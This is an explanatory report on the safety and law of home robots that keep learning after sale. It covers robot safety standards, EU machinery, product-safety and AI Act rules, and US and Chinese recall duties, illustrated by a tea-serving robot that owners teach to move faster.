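*I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) studied people with visual impairments around mobile service robots. As bystanders, they worried mostly about their safety and privacy. Robots on pavements got in their way, and they had no accessible way to find out what sensors a robot carried. A spoken announcement would serve them better than a colored light.

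In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), families tried robots for keeping in touch. Some compared the robot to a security camera or a baby monitor, particularly when it passed on recorded messages instead of live conversation. The study suggests that a robot's presence matters less than who can start an interaction and who can see whom. Children may therefore accept a robot in the living room but object when a parent uses it to look in on them.

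People also seem to value being asked for permission. *For You, Not for Everyone* cites research on robot-assisted coaching in which people trusted the robot more, and found disclosure to a human coach more appropriate, when the user had approved it first. That research concerned the user's own information, but a guest might reasonably expect to be asked before a remote operator connects.

### How far the owner's authority should go

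Owners have a good claim to decide what their robots do. They pay for the robot and live with it every day, and guests do not normally control household devices such as the thermostat. The claim is strongest for someone with a disability who relies on the robot to eat, drink or fetch things. If every visitor or carer could override it, the owner would lose some of the independence the robot was meant to provide. Disabling the robot could be much like taking away the person's wheelchair.

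Owners can decide how a robot makes their own tea, but they cannot accept risks on behalf of other people. A guest can leave, but a child cannot, and a carer who leaves may lose a day's pay. Guests also cannot agree to a danger they don't know about, and they cannot tell by looking at a robot that its owner has spent months asking it for faster tea. Sometimes the danger comes from the owner, as when someone uses a robot to watch or intimidate a partner.

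The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the owner can decide what the robot does, when it does it and how it treats the owner, while each bystander can refuse to let it touch them or send recordings of them outside the house. A disabled owner then keeps full use of the robot, except that it moves more slowly when someone else is within reach.

The law gives bystanders only partial protection. The GDPR gives them rights over the data a company holds about them, but no control over how fast a robot moves. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's face geometry or voiceprint. Sony cited that law when it declined to sell Aibo there. An injured bystander may also be able to claim compensation under liability law.

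The veto for the person at risk is a design proposal, as is the independent safety certification that Azeem and colleagues want for language models that direct robots. In July 2026, two industry bodies in China issued an initiative on companion humanoids that calls for clear ethical boundaries, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), but it is not a law.

Rules for robots on public pavements differ from place to place and sometimes favor the robot. Some American states limit where robots may go, while Pennsylvania's vehicle code gives delivery robots the same rights as pedestrians.

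## What robot safety standards require

A safety standard is a published document that describes how to make a type of product acceptably safe. Manufacturers, test laboratories, public authorities and other experts write these standards. Most robot standards come from ISO, a federation of national standards bodies. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical goods, including household appliances.

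A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, as when a care home agrees to buy only robots that comply. In the EU, a product that complies with certain standards is also legally presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a maker can ignore every "should" and still claim to comply.

Few owners will check a claim that a robot meets a safety standard, because standards bodies charge for their documents. The 2025 standard for industrial robots costs American customers $244, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

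### The method the standards share

Robot standards build on a general method for all machines, which ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design — Risk assessment and risk reduction* (2010) sets out under the number ISO 12100. The maker works through these steps:

1. Define the limits of the machine, including its purpose, its users, the space it works in and how long its parts last.
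2. Identify the hazards in every phase of its life.
3. Estimate each risk from how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.
4. Reduce any risk that is too high, then assess the machine again.

The maker must reduce risk in a set order. It first tries to design the hazard away, for example with a lighter arm and a mug with a lid. If that is not enough, it adds safeguards such as a speed limit or a protective stop. It may rely on information, such as a warning in the manual, only for the risk that remains. A toddler, the tea robot's most vulnerable bystander, cannot read a manual, so a warning protects the child only if someone else follows it.

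The risk assessment for a robot that learns depends heavily on how the maker defines the limits of its use. If the maker assumes that the robot will hand tea to an adult living alone at 0.5 metres per second, the assessment will find few problems. The same robot needs stronger safeguards if the maker assumes that it could work in any household and hand things over as fast as an owner could ever teach it to.

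General standards like ISO 12100 are type A. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as emergency stops, and type-C standards cover one kind of machine. Where a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence.

### ISO 13482 for personal care and service robots

ISO 13482 is the type-C standard that best fits the tea robot. Its current confirmed edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry people. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a consumer brochure from the British standards body BSI, lists fetching drinks among a mobile servant's tasks, so the tea robot would count as one.

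The 2014 edition covers intended users of any age or ability, and conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee, which would include a visit from a toddler. But the standard says that no exhaustive, internationally recognized limits for collision injuries existed when ISO published it, and that later editions might add figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

A separate ISO report describes ways to test such robots. BSI explains that the manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide which tests to run and with what values. If that assessment overlooks that owners can teach the robot to hand over objects at a different speed, the manufacturer could choose its tests carefully and still test only the factory speed.

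ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots in general. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft ISO put to a vote late that year, applies to stationary, mobile and wearable robots in homes and businesses, so it also covers machines such as restaurant tray carriers. It no longer covers robots that carry people, and it adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots riding in lifts.

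For most hazards, the draft covers safe design, then safeguards, then information for users, as ISO 12100 does, and adds a clause on checking the result. The hazards include collisions, mental stress, people not noticing the robot, and the robot's autonomous decisions. Other clauses cover speed control, force control and protection against unauthorized use.

The draft defines a hazardous speed as the speed of a point on the robot that creates an unacceptable risk, and allows that speed to be measured relative to something else. So 1.0 metre per second could be acceptable near the owner's hand but hazardous near a toddler's face. The clause could therefore be adapted quite easily to learned behavior, but none of the draft's headings mentions learning, adaptation or personalization.

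### Whether the revision is in force

In July 2025, ISO registered for approval the final draft of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which would replace the 2014 edition. ISO's status page still listed it as a final draft in mid-June 2026. The testing company Intertek offers a webinar on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" (*Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*), so the revision may have come out since then, or Intertek may have used the year it expected publication.

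Each edition excludes robots manufactured before its publication. On a plain reading, the new edition would not cover a home robot built under the 2014 edition, even if the robot's behavior changed completely in 2028.

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticizes the revision. Lee argues that safety isn't a fixed property of the machine, because a robot changes what people do and people change what the robot senses and does next. The revision acknowledges hazards such as wrong autonomous decisions but, according to Lee, has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from this interaction.

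The criticism is fair if it stays that narrow, because the 2024 draft does contain a clause on verifying autonomous decisions and a mandatory annex on how reliable safety functions must be. But applying them would not necessarily reveal that an owner and a robot had gradually taught each other to rush.

Lee also asks whose gait should set the baseline for normal behavior, and argues that older adults are not systematically represented in the working groups. A committee has to choose somebody's abilities as its reference, and that choice affects people who will never read the standard. In the hallway example, a test with healthy adults approved a speed of 1.0 metre per second, but the grandmother needed 0.3.

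An earlier review, *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), argued that policymakers should look beyond the traditional definition of safety, which covered only physical safety. The draft partly does this with its clauses on mental stress and data privacy, although its scope is still primarily human safety. The 2014 edition also covered pets and property where appropriate.

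### ISO 10218 and the idea of an application

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, so it does not apply to home robots, but it contains the most developed rules for people and robots working close together. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including tools and surroundings.

The new edition states its functional safety requirements more explicitly and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also divides robots into Class I and Class II, with different functional safety requirements for each, according to the foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Robotics — Safety Requirements — Part 1 Industrial Robots* (2024), which adopts the final draft. For Class I robots, the standard includes a test of the highest force the arm can exert.

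ISO 10218 also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the source of the contact limits used earlier. Sárosi describes four modes of collaboration in that specification: the robot could stop when a person came close, be guided by hand, adjust its speed and its distance from the person, or limit the force of contact. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) reports that the new edition removes references to "collaborative modes" and calls for each application to be evaluated.

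A committee member writing in ELE Times advises against the word "cobot", because any robot can work in a collaborative application with the right equipment, such as a laser scanner. Nor is a gentle arm safe in every application. Handing someone scissors is a different application from handing them a sponge, even if the arm moves identically.

This approach suits learning robots well. If an owner teaches the tea robot to pass scissors, the robot has a new application that somebody should assess. In a factory, the company that installs the robot can do this before people start work, but a home has no such company.

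Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on an American standard from September that sets out the responsibilities of businesses using industrial mobile robots. ISO 13482, by contrast, places its safety requirements on the manufacturer and supplier. This is reasonable, since a private owner can hardly be expected to run a formal risk assessment before asking a robot to work faster.

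### Vacuums, consumer robots and humanoids

Robot vacuums and lawnmowers have their own standards, and the revision of ISO 13482 does not cover them. IEC 60335-2-2 covers household vacuum cleaners, IEC 63327 covers commercial floor-cleaning machines and IEC 60335-2-107 covers robotic mowers. The household standards supplement a general appliance standard that deals with hazards such as electric shock, fire and moving parts.

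These rules fit machines that learn little besides a map. A vacuum with a wrong floor plan may miss a corner or get stuck, but it cannot hit anybody harder than it would with a correct one. A mower can do much more damage, so its standard requires fixed protection, such as a blade that stops when somebody lifts the machine. This protection works the same way whatever the mower has learned about the lawn.

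The draft of ISO 13482 applies to a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them falls within its scope, so a humanoid that brings tea would be covered even if it also vacuums.

UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in consumer and commercial settings. It covers electrical and fire hazards as well as those from motion. A test laboratory certifies a model by examining samples, which show how the robot behaves when it leaves the factory. After a year of feedback from its owner, a robot can behave differently from the samples the laboratory examined.

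Humanoids raise a further problem because many of them fall over if they lose power. ISO is developing a standard for this, ISO 25785-1, but only for industrial mobile robots. The website Humanoid Liability reports that the standard's drafters avoided the word "humanoid" so that it would also cover other robots that balance actively, such as four-legged ones. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to publication around mid-2028.

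Even when finished, the standard will not cover home humanoids because its scope is industrial, although their makers could borrow its methods. More than 70 experts contributed to a study of humanoid standards by the engineering association IEEE. In their view, humanoids operate outside existing standards, according to Robotics 24/7's *IEEE releases ‘A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards’*. ISO has also started on requirements common to service and industrial robots, but the document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was still a working draft in April 2026.

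### How reliable a safety function has to be

A robot's speed limit protects a visiting toddler only if the control system enforces it during the visit. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. ISO 13849-1, which the robot standards use, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level allows a certain rate of dangerous failures, which are those that leave people without the protection.

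The last column applies these rates to an invented fleet of 10,000 home robots, each running for 1,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet, at most |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

Such a failure does not always injure someone. For example, the speed limit might stop working while the robot is folding towels in an empty room, and the robot may detect the fault before a visitor arrives.

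The required level depends on whether the injury could be permanent, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. A light bump against the owner's hand during a brief handover causes no permanent injury and is fairly easy to avoid, so the required level is a. A scald could permanently scar a toddler, who cannot be expected to get out of the way, so the required level is d even though the exposure is also brief. A maker that leaves visitors out of the assessment could end up with a speed limit that fails up to 100 times as often as it should.

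To reach a performance level, the maker has to consider more than the failure rate, including the structure of the circuit, how well it detects its own faults, whether one cause could disable several parts, and errors in the design or software. For level d, makers commonly use two channels. For example, two sensors might separately measure the speed of the tea robot's arm, and the arm would stop if either reading exceeded the limit or the readings disagreed. The protection would then still work if one sensor broke.

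Makers can rarely test a complete safety function for long enough to show that it is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a maker would need about three million hours of testing without such a failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days to complete those hours. Engineers can instead calculate the failure rate of a simple circuit from the known failure rates of its parts.

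Learned weights have no such table of failure rates. If a maker completed the 125-day test on a learned policy, the result would apply only to those weights, and the maker might have to repeat the test after the next update.

### A fixed limit around a learned policy

The usual solution is to certify a speed limit for the arm rather than the learned policy that controls it. A separate circuit stops the arm if it exceeds a speed the maker chose before sale, whatever the policy commands. The maker then has to justify the limit for the worst command the policy could issue, but does not have to predict which commands it will learn.

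ISO (2021) applied this idea to machine learning in a short technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5. Its main example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods through a plant. Without AI, the vehicle follows fixed routes at a fixed speed, mostly behind guards. With AI, it chooses its own route and speed and may meet people at random places. The report requires no new method for this vehicle, but the assessment changes:

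- Its speed may vary only within limits set in advance, and its movements must stay inside a set boundary.
- The assessment has to consider higher speeds, harder acceleration, sudden turns and areas with too little clearance.
- Sensors that detect bystanders replace the guards. They slow, stop or redirect the vehicle, and their detection zone changes with its speed.
- Brake wear becomes harder to predict, because the vehicle no longer drives the same way every day.

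In another example, which resembles fleet retraining, a laser cutter learns better ways to remove cut metal parts, and the manufacturer can transfer the learned methods to other machines of the same type. According to the report, this adds no hazard because guards keep people away from the cutting table whatever the machine has learned. A home robot that receives a fleet update has no such guards, because it works where people live.

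The report concludes that ISO 12100 can completely address the risks of AI in machinery, but the report excludes machines designed to act beyond specified limits and does not address AI in safety-related sensors or controls. Its conclusion is convincing for a robot whose learning stays inside fixed limits. It does not establish who can guarantee that those limits suit a particular home.

The exclusion of AI sensors affects how the tea robot's speed can be limited. A limit of 0.16 metres per second at all times is easy to certify because it needs no camera, but owners would find the robot too slow. A limit that applies only near a child needs a sensor that recognizes children, and that sensor becomes part of the safety function. If the sensor relies on a neural network, the maker has to show that the network is reliable enough for level d.

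A laser scanner avoids this problem because it detects that something is nearby without identifying it. The robot could then travel quickly from the kitchen through an empty hallway and slow down for anyone it approached. That would include the owner, who has to be within reach to take the mug, so the robot would have to cover the last half metre slowly unless the maker certified a way to tell the owner from everybody else.

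*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) adopts an international report that describes methods and risks for AI inside a safety function, as well as conventional safety functions that supervise AI. The report offers guidance, so a maker cannot simply cite it as proof that a learned child detector is good enough.

### How little research addresses standards

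Makers can draw on a growing body of research on humanoid safety, but comparatively few studies deal with standards and regulation or with cybersecurity. Sárosi's review covers 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025, selected from 3,973 records in three scientific databases. Fifty of the studies appeared in 2025, up from 10 in 2021. Physical safety was the largest subject, followed by ethical and social questions.

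Sárosi cites an earlier review of experiments in which people collaborated with robots. More than half of the studies referred to no specific safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures. The researchers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but robot makers can't learn from those.

The counts are weak evidence of how hard standards committees are working. Sárosi treated the standards themselves as background, searched only English-language, peer-reviewed publications and could not see unpublished company research, although much of the relevant work happens in committees and companies. The shortage is in public evidence, and it matters most for questions that committees have not settled, such as how to test a robot that changes after sale.

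### Whether the standards assume fixed behavior

Robot safety standards require makers to set limits and control risks within them, and a robot can behave in many ways inside those limits. The standards are therefore more flexible than Sárosi suggests, who writes that they largely assume well-structured, predefined tasks and are hard to apply to humanoids that can learn. That description does fit many of the tests.

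Several existing requirements could cover the tea robot's learning. The maker has to consider reasonably foreseeable use and misuse, which includes an owner asking for faster tea or an impatient owner telling the robot that the toddler has gone home. Speed and force controls can cap how fast and how forcefully the robot moves, whatever it has learned. The clause on autonomous decisions could require the maker either to make wrong decisions rarer or to limit the harm they do. Protection against unauthorized use could keep a guest or a child from teaching the robot to rush, and the manual could explain how to inspect and undo what the robot has learned.

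How well this works depends on the kind of learning:

| Kind of learning | What the maker can assess under existing standards | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | Every value the owner can select | Combinations of settings |
| Stored fact or preference | Decisions that use the stored information | Free text that the robot may interpret in unexpected ways |
| Adapted weights | Fixed limits on speed, force and space | Changes in judgment inside those limits |
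| Fleet retraining | The new version before release | How many old tests to repeat |

A maker can test all of a robot's settings because their number is limited. Suppose the tea robot offers six handover speeds and the maker wants to test each with five objects, four kinds of bystander and three rooms. That makes 360 combinations. With 15,000 simulated trials for each, the maker needs 5.4 million handovers, which is feasible on a computer. The maker can't test every version of the adapted weights, because training can produce far too many.

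The largest omission in the standards is a clear rule for when a learned change needs a new assessment. If a maker required one after every update, a robot that learns daily would spend much of its time waiting for approval. If the maker required one only when the robot exceeded its certified speed, it would miss a learned change that made the robot worse at recognizing children without altering its speed limit.

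A workable rule would probably require a new assessment if learning let the robot handle a new kind of object or work in a new kind of space, or if it lowered the robot's score on a protected safety skill. The rule would also cover many small changes that together took the robot too far from the version the maker last assessed. For the tea robot, a speed increase from 0.50 to 0.55 metres per second might need only an automatic check, while carrying scissors would need a proper assessment even at the original speed.

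Any such rule also needs agreed tests and someone to run them. Owners cannot do this, and laboratories cannot test every robot in its home. The maker could run the tests remotely or build them into the robot. The robot would keep its previous behavior until the new version passed. Standards would then have to specify which results count as a pass, including for children. The lack of injury limits for children is one of the oldest gaps in the field.

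## What product safety law requires of a robot that keeps learning

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will be the main EU safety law for machines from 20 January 2027. It sets requirements that machines must meet before they are sold in the EU, including some specifically for machines that learn. The maker assesses the risks, documents how the machine meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark to declare that the product complies with EU law.

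Until 19 January, makers will sell machines under a directive from 2006. The new Machinery Regulation then replaces it, with no period in which makers can choose between the two laws, according to BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from Germany's occupational safety institute. Which law applies depends on when the maker or importer first supplies the individual robot in the EU. Two identical tea robots, one supplied in December and the other in February, could therefore fall under different laws, although both will keep learning for years.

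### Which home robots count as machinery

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. Robot vacuums, for example, usually fall under the Radio Equipment Directive because most have Wi-Fi. That directive also contains general safety requirements.

Garden robots, by contrast, count as machinery. The Commission's machinery experts consider lawnmower standards, and in April 2026 they discussed a French objection to the standard for ride-on mowers, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A restaurant's tray-carrying robot is also machinery, because it is not for domestic use. Toy law applies to robots designed for children to play with, and a robot with a medical purpose may also have to meet the rules for medical devices.

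Home humanoids are harder to classify. A maker could call one a household appliance, because it does housework and the regulation does not define that term. But the EU has treated the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers robots that fetch drinks, as a machinery standard. So a humanoid that carries things to people is more likely to count as machinery, as is the tea robot.

### Limits that teaching may not change

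The Machinery Regulation's most important requirement for the tea robot concerns control systems. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during any learning phase. This comes close to requiring a safety envelope.

An operator is anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, which includes the owner. A toddler within reach of the arm is an "exposed person", and the requirements protect exposed persons even if they have nothing to do with the machine.

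The maker's risk assessment must also include hazards that were foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the robot's behavior. A maker that lets owners ask for faster handovers intends the speed to change, so it must assess the fastest handover an owner could teach. It is less clear whether this requirement covers changes that nobody intended, such as when a robot that learns to hand over tea faster also starts handing over scissors faster.

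Three further rules apply to control systems that are self-evolving and work with some autonomy:

- The robot must not act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- It must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the robot at any time to keep it safe.

The first of these is difficult to apply at home. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the user often decides what a robot does and where, and that both change often. Mahler expects future standards to deal with this. Until then, much depends on how the maker words the defined task. The rule restricts very little if the task is "help around the home", but if it is "hand over drinks in the kitchen", the owner cannot teach the robot to bring scissors upstairs.

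The record-keeping rules also have gaps. They require one record to be kept for a year, and a separate log of interventions and new versions of safety software to be kept for five. If a learned preference, such as the owner's taste for fast tea, is outside the safety system, neither record clearly has to include it. Another rule requires the robot to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, which might cover the preference. The one-year and five-year records exist only so that the maker can prove compliance when an authority asks, though Mahler notes that other laws could require the maker to disclose them.

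Under the regulation, a self-evolving robot should, where relevant, respond appropriately to people in general, but it has to communicate what it is about to do, and why, only to operators. The robot therefore has to tell its owner why it is speeding up, but not a bystander. Makers must also consider the psychological stress of sharing a space with the robot. Mahler gives the example of a tall robot that intimidates children or elderly people.

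### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

Makers can assess most machines themselves. For six categories in Annex I, Part A of the Machinery Regulation, they must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has approved. Two of these categories involve learning, namely safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving" behavior that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machinery with such a system built in.

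The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also cover models that the maker trained once and then froze. Intertek (2025) notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen models, so outside assessment of AI safety functions would be the norm under the broader reading and the exception under the narrower one.

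Intertek favors the broad reading. It argues that the danger comes from behavior a system has learned rather than been explicitly programmed to perform, and that such behavior is hard to predict even after the learning has stopped. Intertek sells testing services and would benefit from more compulsory assessments, but others read the law similarly. Murphy (2026), an in-house lawyer at the automation company Pilz, writes in *Machine head* that the phrase covers AI-based safety systems.

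The law's purpose gives this reading some support. Mahler cites a recital (an introductory passage that explains the reasons for a law) that justifies the stricter rules by pointing to "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen neural network also depends on its training data and is as opaque as one that is still learning.

The wording fits the narrow reading better. Annex III treats evolution as something that happens during the machine's life and that the maker has to foresee when selling it. A frozen model's behavior stopped evolving when training ended, so it doesn't match that description, even though Intertek argues that such a model shows a form of evolved behavior when it recognizes patterns it has never seen.

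However, the narrow reading oddly leaves out fleet retraining. Suppose a maker sends its robots a new child detector every month, and each version stays fixed once installed. None of these detectors would count as self-evolving, even if a robot's behavior changed more in a year than that of a robot that adjusts a few weights at home.

The Commission has not settled the question. Its expert group approved four draft chapters of a guide to the regulation on 5 November 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the chapter on AI safety functions was not among them because the editorial group had not fully agreed on it. Even the finished guide will not be binding. A cautious maker would pay to have a frozen detector assessed anyway, because selling the robot without an assessment would be illegal if one turned out to be compulsory.

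### Two ways to limit the tea robot's speed

In the first design, the robot learns how fast its owner likes tea to be served, but a separate, fixed circuit with a laser scanner slows the arm whenever anyone is close. In the second design, a learned model looks for children in the camera images and sets the speed limit itself.

| Design | Outside assessment, narrow reading | Outside assessment, broad reading |
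|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences behind a fixed limiter | No | No |
| Learned limiter, frozen before sale | No | Yes |
| Learned limiter that keeps learning at home | Yes | Yes |

The first design avoids compulsory assessment because its learned part does not ensure a safety function. The robot still has self-evolving behavior, so it must stay within its defined tasks and people must be able to correct it. The maker must also choose a suitable speed limit. A circuit that allowed 1.0 metre per second everywhere would be fixed and reliable, but it would let the robot move a mug past a toddler's face at about six times the limit calculated for an adult's face.

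Some robots would look like the first design but legally count as the second. For example, if a fixed circuit has two speed limits, 1.0 and 0.16 metres per second, and a learned child detector chooses between them, the detector is part of the safety function.

When a notified body assesses a system built into a robot, it looks only at that system. For example, it could test how well a detector recognizes toddlers without examining how the owner's requests change the robot's other behavior.

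The dispute matters less for detectors that a supplier sells separately. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I, so their makers may assess them without outside review only if they fully apply standards that cover all the requirements. European Commission minutes record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. Even on the narrow reading, a frozen detector would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body for now.

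These rules could discourage makers from using AI where it would help, because a maker can avoid the outside assessment by leaving out the child detector and slowing the robot around everyone.

### The General Product Safety Regulation

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains the most direct reference to learning for consumer products outside the Machinery Regulation, such as robot vacuums. It has applied since 13 December 2024. Compliance & Risks' *EU Product Safety Reform* (2023) explains that it also covers used and repaired products, so it applies to shops that sell second-hand robots.

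Anyone assessing a product's safety under this law must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" if the nature of the product requires it, according to the legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *The general safety requirement and its assessment*. Aonghus Heatley, a lawyer at the firm Fieldfisher, told Compliance Week that the assessment has to cover a product's entire lifespan, including updates and other changes.

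The product safety rule on learning is much weaker than the rules for machinery. It requires the maker to consider learning, but not to set fixed limits, log decisions or provide a way to correct the robot. A robot is also not legally dangerous merely because a competitor's robot is safer.

When a product has its own safety rules, the general product safety regulation applies only to aspects those rules do not cover, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU general product safety*. Low-voltage law, for example, requires protection against non-electrical dangers "revealed by experience". If an owner taught a robot a dangerous habit last month, the danger might be too new to have been revealed by experience, and the general regulation could then apply.

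### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment of that product. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

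For machinery, the amendments move the technical requirements for high-risk AI from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write the new requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganizing the duties rather than removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The other requirements in Annex III, including the ban on teaching a robot to exceed its safety limits, still apply from January 2027.

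The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component". AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger someone. The software that learns how fast the owner likes tea brought is there for convenience. If the robot has a reliable speed limiter, the software's mistakes about speed should not endanger anyone. It would therefore probably not be a safety component, though it probably would be without the limiter.

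Under the AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk only if product law also requires an outside assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" therefore affects which systems are high-risk. If the narrow reading is correct, a frozen child detector built into a robot would not need assessment by a notified body under the machine-learning categories. It would then probably not be high-risk, and the new duties to monitor it and report incidents would not apply.

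A home robot that counts as a household appliance could avoid these duties even if its child detector kept learning. EU radio law lets makers assess the general safety of their own products, and the amended AI Act does not count outside assessments that cover only other risks, such as radio interference. Makers of home humanoids would therefore have a strong incentive to call them appliances.

The AI Act covers some software regardless of the machine it runs on. Mahler's example is emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Act prohibits in most cases. A care home robot that learned from the annoyed faces of staff could break this rule even if it never touched anyone. The Act's rules for AI that is high-risk because of its use, rather than because it is part of a product, apply from 2 December 2027.

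### When fleet data reveal a dangerous habit

Suppose a maker has 10,000 tea robots in homes and examines their logs. In 40 homes, the owners have taught the robot to hand over tea quickly, and each of these robots does this within reach of a small child about once a week. That makes about 2,000 such handovers a year. If one in 500 scalds the child, the maker should expect four scalds a year, although none has happened yet.

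Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker with "reason to believe" that its robots do not comply must immediately correct them, withdraw them from sale or recall them, even if no one has been injured. If the robots put people at risk, the maker must also immediately inform the authorities in every EU country where it sold them. The logs would be strong evidence that the robots do not comply, because their control systems should have prevented owners from teaching the robots something hazardous.

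The quickest correction would probably be a software update that limits the robot's speed near people, with a check that every robot has installed it. An email asking owners to be careful would not be enough, because the regulation, like ISO 12100, ranks warnings last among the ways to reduce risk.

If the robot were an appliance, the maker would have similar duties under the General Product Safety Regulation once it had reason to believe the product was dangerous, and would also have to warn consumers. If a product causes a death or serious injury, the maker must notify the authorities without undue delay, and this duty also covers machinery. In a recall, the maker must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund.

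EU law is less demanding about finding the habit in the first place. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to test samples of products already on the market and keep a register of complaints, but only where the risks justify it. It has no general requirement to search fleet data for dangerous habits. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes in its summary of the amendments that the requirements due by August 2028 must include monitoring after sale, but only for high-risk AI.

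A maker that keeps all learning on the robot to protect privacy might therefore never notice the 40 homes. It could detect the pattern without collecting any video if each robot reported only how many fast handovers it made near a small person.

### The United States

The United States does not generally require consumer products to be approved before sale, so a company can sell a home humanoid without first showing it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household products. Products designed mainly for children need independent testing, but having a child in the house does not make a tea robot a children's product. The CPSC generally has no authority over robots made only for workplaces.

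The maker's most important duties begin after sale. It must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports concluding that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the maker is unsure whether it must report, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

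The maker of the tea robots would probably have to report what happened in the 40 homes to the CPSC, even if no one had been hurt. Under the CPSC's rules, a product that works as designed can still be defective if the design creates a risk of injury, so the robots could be defective even if they did exactly what their owners taught them.

The CPSC can order a recall, but usually only after a formal hearing, so it negotiates most recalls with companies. A manufacturer that is ready to start a recall within 20 working days of filing its report can use a fast-track procedure, in which the agency's staff make no preliminary finding that the product is hazardous.

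Peloton's Tread+ treadmill shows what can happen when a company resists. In April 2021, the CPSC publicly warned households with children to stop using it after one child died and others were pulled underneath. Peloton objected at first but agreed to a recall in May. In 2023 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, partly for failing to report the hazard immediately. As in the tea example, some of those at risk were children not using the machine.

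### China

China has been developing standards for humanoids. In February 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid and embodied AI standards, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The framework lists the standards China needs but does not itself set technical limits, such as how fast a robot's hand may move. The July initiative on companion humanoids is not binding either.

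Rules that China's internet regulator first proposed in December 2025 cover AI that imitates human personality and forms emotional relationships with users. They address issues such as emotional dependence and the protection of minors. They are relevant to what a companion robot says to a lonely owner, but have little to do with whether it performs physical tasks safely, such as handing over a cup of tea.

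A dangerous habit that a robot has learned would fall under China's general recall rules for consumer products, which have applied since 2020. A maker that learns of a possible defect must investigate immediately. If the product has caused or could cause death or serious injury, the maker must report to the provincial market regulator within two working days. Once it confirms a defect, it must stop making and selling the product, warn consumers and carry out a recall.

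These rules define a defect as an unreasonable danger that is common to a batch, model or category of products. The maker could argue that only 40 of its 10,000 robots had learned the habit, so the danger was not common to the model. The regulator's best reply would be that all 10,000 share the design that allowed the habit, so owners could have taught it to any of them.

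## Who is liable when a robot taught by its owner causes harm

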